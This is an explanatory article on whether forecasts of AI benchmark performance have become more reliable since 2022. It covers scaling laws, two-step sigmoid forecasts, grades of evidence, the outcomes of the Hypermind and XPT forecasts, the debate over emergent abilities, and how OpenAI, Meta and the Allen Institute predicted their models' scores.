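# Whether forecasts of AI capabilities have become more reliable since 2022

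## What a capability forecast is and when it counts as tested

A capability forecast is a prediction of how well an AI model will perform some task, made before anyone has run the test. The task is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or problems with a scoring rule. The forecast is usually a score, for example, that a particular model, or the best model at a given date, will solve 60% of the problems. Developers want such forecasts because large training runs are expensive and because they would like to know what safeguards a model needs before it exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, estimates that the computing to train a leading model costs about $500 million. It projects that capabilities will advance substantially by 2030 if current trends hold, but concludes that researchers cannot reliably predict when a specific capability will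 appear. Since 2022 researchers have proposed several ways to improve forecasts, and judging whether any of them worked requires a few defined terms and a standard of evidence.

### Loss, compute and benchmark scores

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining loss measures the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed, averaged over many positions. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always assigned it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

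Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens of training text, then by six. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

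After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage produces reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer and use more computation on each question. A formula whose only input is pretraining compute leaves out both post-training and the computation used to answer questions. This is a problem for forecasters because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to these two factors.

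Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and surrounding software. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a deliberately simple setup on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering problems, and it solved about 33%. The best public setup known to use the same model solved 62.2%. A forecast of a model's score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of setup.

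### Why loss became predictable

Loss lends itself to forecasting because it falls smoothly as compute grows. The usual scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss or a score to compute, model size or data, is a power law with a constant added:

L(C) = aC^(−k) + c

Here C is training compute, and a and k are positive numbers that researchers estimate from small training runs. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a human text. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05 (in a version without c), so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used over 400 models to separate the effect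 of model size N from that of training tokens D, with the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. They concluded that developers should increase N and D in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, a model four times its size. Chinchilla performed better.

The two studies agree on the general form of the law but not on how to divide extra compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data, whereas equal scaling gives roughly 3.2 times each. A curve can fit well and still reflect flaws in the training runs behind it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with very small models, from 4 million parameters upwards. When the researchers tried four settings of the training hyperparameters, such as the learning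 rate, at each size, they could see no law. With 64 settings the law was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. The paper adds that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. So even loss is predictable mainly for someone who controls the training recipe and has tuned it carefully.

### From compute to a score

A benchmark score cannot follow a power law for long, because it has a floor and a ceiling. On questions with four options, guessing earns 25%, and nothing earns more than 100%. Researchers therefore tend to use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

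y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + b)))

The score y runs from 0 to 1, and x is the forecaster's input, often the logarithm of compute or a release date. The parameter a sets how steep the curve is, and b shifts it sideways. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the curve has this shape because a weak model answers at random, a strong one approaches a perfect score, and the rise happens in between. The paper adds two parameters so that the curve's floor and height can vary by task.

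The difficulty for forecasting lies in that rise. When ax + b equals −4 the curve stands at 2%, and when it equals 0 the curve stands at 50%. Someone who has only scores near the floor must work out from tiny differences where the climb begins, and a small mistake in a or b moves it a long way. (Abrupt climbs of this sort are behind much of the talk of "emergent" abilities.)

A one-step forecast predicts a benchmark score directly from compute or date. A two-step forecast first predicts an intermediate quantity and then predicts the score from that. Bhagia and colleagues use a model's size and training data to predict its loss on the benchmark's correct answers, then convert that loss to accuracy with a sigmoid. Pimpale and colleagues fit a straight line from release date to a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and then fit a sigmoid from rating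 to benchmark score. Each step involves a simpler relationship than the direct one from compute or date to score. Forecasters can also fit the sigmoid to many models, including those well behind the frontier.

In a two-step forecast, an error in the first step carries into the second. On ARC, a pair of tests made of school science questions, Bhagia's team overestimated the loss and so underestimated the accuracy. Whether the extra step makes a forecast more accurate seems to depend on the case. In the work by Bhagia's team, direct forecasts missed by more than 30 points on average and two-step forecasts by about 4. Pimpale's team found that predicting the Elo rating first reduced the typical error when they started from release date (from 0.125 to 0.095 on a scale of 0 to 1) but increased it when they started from compute (from 0.119 to 0.197).

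### Grades of evidence

A good fit to known data is the weakest evidence for a forecasting method, because almost any flexible curve will pass close to points its author already has. Bhagia and colleagues report fitting error and prediction error separately. For the small models used to fit them, their task-loss curves were off by an average of 0.2% to 1.2%, depending on the task, compared with averages of 5.2% and 6.6% for the two large target models.

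A random holdout, in which the researcher sets aside some models at random, fits the curve to the rest and checks it against those set aside, is somewhat better. But most of the held-out models will fall between the others in size and date, and many will share a family with a model used in the fit, meaning that one developer trained both with the same recipe at different sizes. The check therefore mostly tests how well the curve fills gaps in the data, while a forecast has to go beyond the data.

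In a backtest, the researcher fits a forecasting method to older models and scores it on newer ones that already exist. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then fitted on the first group to predict the second, on the first two to predict the third, and so on. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used a similar design but split the models by training compute instead of release date. They fitted on 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and predicted 30 larger ones.

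Both designs fit the formula without using the newer models' scores, but the researcher can still look up those scores while choosing the formula, the benchmarks and the cut-off. Pimpale's team compared six methods in this way on very few frontier models, so luck probably contributed to the best method's result.

A forecaster who preregisters publishes the formula or the number before the result exists, and so can't adjust it to fit. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them about four months later on 20 newly released models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, before training was complete. OpenAI kept the record of that registration itself, so it is slightly weaker evidence to an outsider than a public record would be.

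A forecast published early can't be counted as accurate until the result is known. The strongest evidence comes from a forecast that put a number on the public record before anyone knew the result, and was then compared with the event that settled it. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that agents with strong elicitation might solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. The result could publicly show that forecast to be wrong, and choosing a different formula afterward could not change that.

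These grades rank the quality of the tests, so a method can do badly on a highly graded test. We learn more about a method from a clear miss on a resolved forecast than from a perfect fit to old data.

### What the forecaster has to know in advance

A forecast can pass a strict test and still depend on information that nobody has when they need the forecast. Ruan and colleagues' formulas predict a model's score on one task from its scores on standard benchmarks. These forecasts are conditional, because nobody can make one for a new model until someone has built the model and run those benchmarks. The forecast "Agents will solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by January 2026" is unconditional, because using it requires knowing only the date.

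Compute is the other common condition. A developer decides how much compute to use, but an outsider looking two years ahead has to forecast it, and a modest disagreement about its annual growth becomes a large one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, or 25-fold over two years; threefold annual growth would make it ninefold. The outsider can't easily check the forecast of compute afterwards either, because, as Pimpale and colleagues note, the training compute of most frontier models is no longer public. Pimpale and colleagues forecast from release dates mainly for this reason. They treat the date as a stand-in for growing compute and better algorithms together, so the forecast assumes that both continue at something like their past pace.

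### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure is absolute error in points. If the forecast was 60% and the result 66%, the error is 6 points. Some researchers prefer relative error, which divides that gap by the actual result. An error of 2 points is a relative error of 4% on a score of 50 but 20% on a score of 10. Others average the squares of the errors and take the square root, which gives large misses more weight. Errors in points understate misses near the maximum score. If the forecast was 90% and the result 95%, the error is only 5 points, but the model made half as many mistakes as the forecaster expected.

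A careful forecast also comes with an interval. An 80% interval should contain the result about eight times in ten, so one hit proves little, and a forecaster can get any number of hits by making the intervals very wide. Pimpale and colleagues computed their intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamplings of the data. These intervals reflect how much the forecast depends on which models happened to be in the sample, but not the chance that the sigmoid is the wrong curve or that a new training method changes the trend. The team warned that its forecasts might be too conservative because they didn't account for the extra computation that reasoning models use.

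Finally, a forecast's error means little without a baseline to compare it with. One is the no-change baseline, which predicts that the latest known score will stay the same. If the best score on a benchmark is 40% and rises to 42% a year later, a forecaster who predicted 45% missed by 3 points and did worse than the no-change baseline, which missed by 2. On a benchmark where scores are climbing fast, no-change is too easy to beat, and a straight line through the last few results is a fairer baseline. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute had a calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) of 2.2% on models unlike those in the fit. A baseline that ignored compute had an error of 3.6%, so most of the sigmoid's accuracy was available without using compute.

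If forecasts have become more reliable since 2022, at least one of three things should have happened: errors shrank at the same lead time, intervals came to contain the results about as often as they should, or methods began to work on more kinds of task. Lead time can be measured in months or as the gap in compute between the models a forecaster learns from and the model being forecast. GPT-4 used at least 1,000 times the compute of the models from which OpenAI predicted its HumanEval results. The two models that Bhagia and colleagues forecast used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small model, estimating compute as six operations per parameter per training token. Comparing the two projects' errors directly would therefore favor the later one, because it forecast across a smaller gap.

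The range of tasks needs the same care, because researchers tend to leave out what they cannot predict. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest HumanEval problems from its forecast because the smaller models solved them too rarely to give a usable estimate. Bhagia's team left two benchmarks out of its main set because their scores were noisy. Both decisions are defensible, but they mean that the published errors describe the more predictable tasks.

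## Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 and how they turned out

Some of the first numerical forecasts of AI capabilities to be tested publicly came from human judgment rather than fitted curves. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters using a proper scoring rule, under which they expect to earn the most by reporting the probabilities they believe. The prizes were small, about $20 per person for each question.

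Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and the model has to produce the answer itself. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognizes actions in short videos, and a robustness test measures how well a system classifies the small images of CIFAR-10 after an adversary has altered them to mislead it.

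| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more only about 5% of the time. The MATH and MMLU questions weren't independent, because better language models raise both scores, but the misses were still large. The forecasters did do better than a forecast of no change. The best scores in 2021 were 6.9% on MATH and about 44% on MMLU, so a no-change forecast would have missed by about 43 points on MATH and 24 on MMLU.

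The MATH error was large partly because of timing. Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question resolved. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been about 6 points too high. The best score on a given date depends on when a handful of laboratories publish, which a smooth curve cannot represent.

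Steinhardt considered whether the errors came from the forecasters or their tools. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which probably hurt them on MMLU. The limit explains less of the error on MATH, where Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong general record, did not use the full width allowed. He later thought it very likely that 50.3% would have exceeded his 95th percentile even with better tools. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, with no restriction on the shape of the forecast. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the score would pass 50.3% by then, but it did so in 2022.

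Forecasters had few results to extrapolate from. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. This was a reasonable conclusion, and Minerva partly confirmed it. Google trained a large existing model further on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. The MMLU record came from Chinchilla, which divided compute differently between model size and data. Forecasters could still have allowed for such changes in method by checking how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks soon after their release. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

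The contest's longer forecasts were no more accurate on MATH. The medians were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, with an interval of roughly 40% to 60% for 2025. Steinhardt had called the 2025 figure surprisingly high when he first saw it. The actual score in June 2023 was already 69.6%, and *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus about the best result by the start of 2025, resolved at 94.8%. Forecasters on that question finished with a median of 95%, but they could revise their predictions until closing day, so the match is almost no evidence of what they expected in 2021.

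### The second year

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts of AI performance on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in June 2023, and he compared them with those of Hypermind and Metaculus. The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter from GPT-4. They fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, so he had expected slightly more progress than occurred on MATH and slightly less on MMLU. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had forecast slightly better than he had. The crowd forecast recorded in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* had a median of 76.3%, with the middle half of the distribution between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was just below that range, so the crowd had overestimated progress on MATH, which was unusual for a crowd forecast of AI.

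Hypermind's forecasters predicted the MATH result well but badly missed the MMLU result, which again fell far outside their distribution. In July their median for MMLU was 72.5%, 14 points too low, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the methods behind Minerva and Chinchilla should already give 74.2%. They could revise their forecasts until 14 August, and his were public. A reader asked him whether some of the Hypermind forecasts were left over from the year before, which would help explain the error.

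Two questions are thin evidence that anyone had learned to forecast, and one of the people ranked did the ranking. But Steinhardt had written down his reasons in advance, so he could check those too. He had expected gains on MATH from better voting, more mathematical training data, better step-by-step prompting and perhaps a larger or better-trained model. Looking back, he guessed that about 11 of the points gained came from GPT-4's greater size and better training, and about 8 from training it to write solutions step by step. He had left out the effect of more general pretraining data, and had not considered that a new system might use less mathematical data than Minerva, which it did. The paper that set the record also reported a method that improved on majority voting by about 10 more points, but this did not count because it used training data that the question's rules excluded. That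 the result fell near the middle of the forecast distribution therefore depended on errors that roughly cancelled and on the rule that excluded the higher score.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), began in the summer of 2022 and asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were subject experts and the others were superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants forecast alone, argued in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages, with prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

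The tournament asked forecasters to predict performance on MATH and MMLU in 2024. In the first stage, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH at 55%, which Minerva almost reached that same summer. Steinhardt attributes the low figure to the superforecasters missing Minerva, possibly for lack of time. They later raised their forecasts. The AI experts' final median was 80%, close to Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95%, compared with his 97.5%. He thought that their central estimates were good but that they left too little room for surprise.

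Three years later, the organizers scored the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. It covers MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts), and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
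|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave the four outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. A single event with a 25% probability is not very surprising, but both groups erred in the same direction on all four questions. That is weaker evidence against them than four independent errors would be, because most of the errors had the same cause, which was faster progress in language models than the forecasters expected. The forecasters were not generally pessimistic about technology, since they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

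The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the whole tournament. Across all 38 resolved questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical individual forecaster did worse than both a forecast of no change and one that simply extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend forecast. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which a no-change forecast is hard to beat, but it would have been very inaccurate on MATH.

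It is uncertain how much weight to give the AI experts' figures, because Hadshar counts only five to nine experts on the tournament's questions about advanced AI and artificial general intelligence. Later surveys, such as the one on 2025 analyzed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, provide more evidence of how accurately informed people forecast.

### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

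While these forecasts were open, researchers argued about whether capabilities could be forecast at all. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that developers can predict a model's loss, which helps them justify the cost of a large training run, but they may have no idea which tasks the model will be able to do.

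OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, and accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose abruptly with size. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Any reasonable extrapolation from the models under 6 billion parameters would have predicted scores near zero for the larger ones.

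Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and added that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. That is a strong claim about forecasting. The definition depends on which models someone has tested and how finely they measured them, and it doesn't rule out that some other measurement on the small models would have given warning. (Ruan and colleagues later tried to predict several of these tasks by fitting curves across model families.)

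Hypermind's forecasters faced a different problem on MATH from that of abrupt gains with size. GPT-3's arithmetic improved when OpenAI made the model bigger while keeping its methods broadly the same, but for Minerva, Google changed the training data and the way the model arrived at its answers. A perfect theory of how scores rise with compute would have helped forecasters predict GPT-3's arithmetic, but would have helped only partly with Minerva's MATH score.

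### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, the scorer accepts it only if every token is right, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then p^10, which is about 0.1% when p is 50%, 35% when p is 90%, and 60% when p is 95%.

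By the definition of loss, per-token accuracy p = e^(−loss), so the chance of ten correct tokens is e^(−10 × loss). A per-token accuracy of 90% corresponds to a loss of about 0.105. If a developer starts from eight times that loss and halves it five times, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.02% to 1.5%, 12%, 35%, 59% and 77%. Although the loss falls by the same proportion each time, a plot of the scores stays almost flat at first and then climbs steeply.

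If that explanation is right, a less strict metric should make the jump disappear. The three researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or remove to correct the answer, and found steady improvement with model size. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 200 questions, so they also ran more questions and found that the smaller models did better than chance. In the BIG-bench collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics, an exact match with the right answer and a multiple-choice grade that gives no partial credit. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

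Wei's team had anticipated part of this. They noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and that loss on some of these tasks improved in small models whose scores had not. But they doubted that long answers fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks. Schaeffer and his co-authors answered that multiple-choice grading can also hide gradual gains. When they replaced it with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps they examined disappeared.

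This is good evidence that something improves smoothly beneath many of the jumps, but weaker evidence that anyone can forecast the jumps, since all these tests used models that already existed. Users also want fully correct answers, because a sum with nine digits right out of ten is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Forecasting when a model will become useful for such work therefore requires converting the smooth measure back into the strict one, which magnifies errors. If a forecaster predicts 92% accuracy per token and the true figure is 95%, the predicted chance of a fully correct ten-token answer is 43%, against an actual 60%. For a hundred-token answer, the chance is 13% at 98% accuracy per token and 37% at 99%.

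The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that only one sequence of tokens is correct. These assumptions are roughly true for a sum but not for a MATH solution, where the model can reach the answer by many routes and may correct its own mistakes. For a task like that, a forecaster has to use data, preferably from models that sometimes succeed, to estimate how the smooth quantity relates to the score.

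## How developers predicted the scores of GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo 2

Before training a large model, its developer can train a series of smaller models with the same data and architecture, give each one the same problems many times, and measure how the success rate changes with size. Outsiders who compare finished models from different companies cannot hold the data and architecture constant. OpenAI, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI have each published forecasts of this kind for their own models, under conditions about as favorable as a forecaster of capabilities can have.

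### GPT-4

OpenAI wanted training methods that behave predictably because tuning a run as large as GPT-4's by trial and error was impractical. It forecast GPT-4's final loss, which measured the model's error on internal OpenAI code kept out of the training data. The forecast used a power law plus a constant, fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results. It reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and plots the two together, but it does not give a numerical forecast error.

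The HumanEval forecast started from models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The pass rate on a programming problem is the share of a model's attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged it over a set of problems P, and fitted this formula:

−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

E_P is the average over the problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left-hand side behaves like a loss, since it is zero for a model that always passes and grows as pass rates fall. If it starts at 4 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, the geometric mean of the pass rates rises from 2% to 14%, then 37%, then 61%.

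The score that people quote for a benchmark is the average pass rate, not the geometric mean. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. To calculate the average from the geometric mean, a forecaster also has to know how widely pass rates differ between problems. GPT-4's published HumanEval score was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI published no advance prediction of that score.

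OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. It used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, and sorted these into six groups by difficulty, based on the smaller models' results. Averaging over a group probably helped, because the pass rate on a single problem sometimes falls as models grow.

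OpenAI based its registered forecasts only on information available before training began. It published the chart for the third-easiest group of problems and calls that forecast very accurate. It reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

The formula suggests a possible reason for the miss on the easiest problems. As compute grows, αC^(−k) shrinks toward zero, so the predicted pass rate approaches 100%. Ambiguous problems or faulty tests would keep the real pass rate below that, and the shortfall would appear first in the group with the highest forecast. OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation, but a later experiment lends it some support. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried a related formula on a 70-billion-parameter model at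 ByteDance, with and without a ceiling below 100%. Removing the ceiling raised the error from 0.5 to 4.1 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 1.4 to 4.0 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

OpenAI also gave an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. The Hindsight Neglect task describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision given the odds at the time. It came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models did get worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extending that trend would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still. The HumanEval formula would not have helped either, because with a positive k it can only describe improvement.

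### Llama 3 405B

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta forecast the accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model on ARC Challenge, the harder of the two ARC tests. That model has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta trained smaller models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. At each budget it trained several sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses, and took the lowest point as the best use of that much compute. The forecast then had two steps. Meta fitted a straight line relating the compute of these best models to their loss on the correct answers of ARC Challenge, then used a sigmoid to convert that loss to accuracy.

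To fit the sigmoid, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which it had trained on different data and with a different tokenizer. The largest of them had used roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-fiftieth of the compute of Llama 3 405B. Meta extrapolated the loss much further, to 3,800 times the compute of the largest run used in that fit, which is close to the four orders of magnitude it claims. Including the older models meant assuming that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with the same loss on the answers would also have the same accuracy.

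Meta reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final result, but shows the error only in a chart, without giving a figure. ARC Challenge may also have been an easy benchmark to forecast. After post-training, the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models scored 83.4%, 94.8% and 96.9%. If the pretrained 405B model was similarly close to 100%, the sigmoid was almost flat there, and even a sizable error in the predicted loss would have barely changed the predicted accuracy. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the 405B model scored 51.1%, would have been a better test. Meta writes that it forecast performance on "benchmark data sets" but shows the result for only one.

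### OLMo 2 and the ladder of small models

The Allen Institute for AI trains the OLMo models and publishes their data and code. Bhagia's team at the institute reported its errors in much more detail than OpenAI or Meta did, giving them for each benchmark and each step of the prediction. The team's "ladder" consists of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The team trained each size for four durations, from 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann's team recommended, to 200. Meta had searched for the best model at every compute budget, which Bhagia's team avoided by fixing the sizes in advance.

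The whole ladder of small models took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 3.2% of the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter target model, 1.3% of that used for the 13-billion-parameter target, and less than 1% of the two together. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the small models' compute to 0.1% of the 7B target's, the prediction error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%.

For MMLU, the fitted formula for the first step was:

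L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

L is the loss on the correct answer, measured in bits per byte of text, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second step turned the loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

At a loss of 0.62 this gives an accuracy of 63%, and at 0.72 it gives 54%, so an error of 0.1 in the loss changes the accuracy by about 9 points. The same error changes it by about 20 points at the middle of the curve for HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and by about 5 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

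The table gives relative errors in percent. For the 7B model, the column "accuracy from true loss" gives the error when the team put the model's actual loss into the sigmoid, which is the error from the second step alone.

| Benchmark | 7B: loss | 7B: accuracy from true loss | 7B: final accuracy | 13B: loss | 13B: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
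| PIQA | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Social IQa | 4.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 18.5 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 16.0 | 11.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0 | 7.6 | 16.9 | 9.4 | 17.5 |

The final accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 5.9% for the 7B model and 6.1% for the 13B model, about the same as the loss forecasts (5.2% and 6.6%). This does not show that accuracy is as predictable as loss in general, because the loss here covers only the correct answers to one benchmark. For the loss on C4, a large collection of web text, the team's curve was off by only 2.0% and 3.8%. Percentage errors in loss and accuracy are also not directly comparable. On CommonsenseQA, the loss forecast for the 13B model was 18.5% off, but the accuracy forecast was only 4.7% off because the sigmoid has a gentle slope.

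On ARC-Challenge, both steps erred in the same direction, and the final forecast missed by 10 points for the 7B model and 11 for the 13B model. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and Social IQa, which concerns social situations, the final error for the 7B model was smaller than the error of either step, so the two errors must have partly cancelled. An accurate final forecast can therefore come from two inaccurate steps, most clearly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions and one of two benchmarks that the team left out of its main set as too noisy. The predicted loss on BoolQ was off by 11.4% and the conversion by 4.3%, but the final accuracy forecast was off by only 1.8%. The final forecast for WinoGrande, the other omitted benchmark, was off by 8.9%. Including both would have left the average error for the 7B model almost unchanged, so omitting them did not make the method look more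 accurate.

Meta's forecast and the ladder both underestimated accuracy on ARC Challenge. Meta described its error as slight, even though it extrapolated across far more compute. The OLMo 7B model scored about 62%, on the steep part of the sigmoid curve, whereas Llama 3 405B was probably on the flat part. Meta also had the Llama 2 models to help fit its curve, while the ladder's largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters.

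### Where the second step goes wrong

One weakness of the second step is that the loss on the correct answer doesn't account for the probabilities of the wrong answers. A model may give the correct answer more probability than before and still choose a wrong answer whose probability has risen more. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models assign to wrong answers.

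Bhagia's team tried to improve the forecasts with an intermediate quantity that compares the correct answer with the alternatives. The average error of the second step fell from 3.6% to 2.75%, but the final forecasts got worse on several benchmarks. On MMLU, the errors grew from less than 1 point to 9 and 10 points. The new quantity varies within such a narrow range that tiny errors matter. On PIQA, for example, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%.

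The team also looked for a way to identify unreliable forecasts in advance. It measured how much the loss of its largest ladder model fluctuated near the end of training. Across ten benchmarks, this noise had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step for the 7B model. But the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.3 without WinoGrande, which has by far the noisiest loss and the largest error. Across all ten benchmarks, the noise also has a correlation of only about 0.3 with the final error, the one that matters to users of the forecast.

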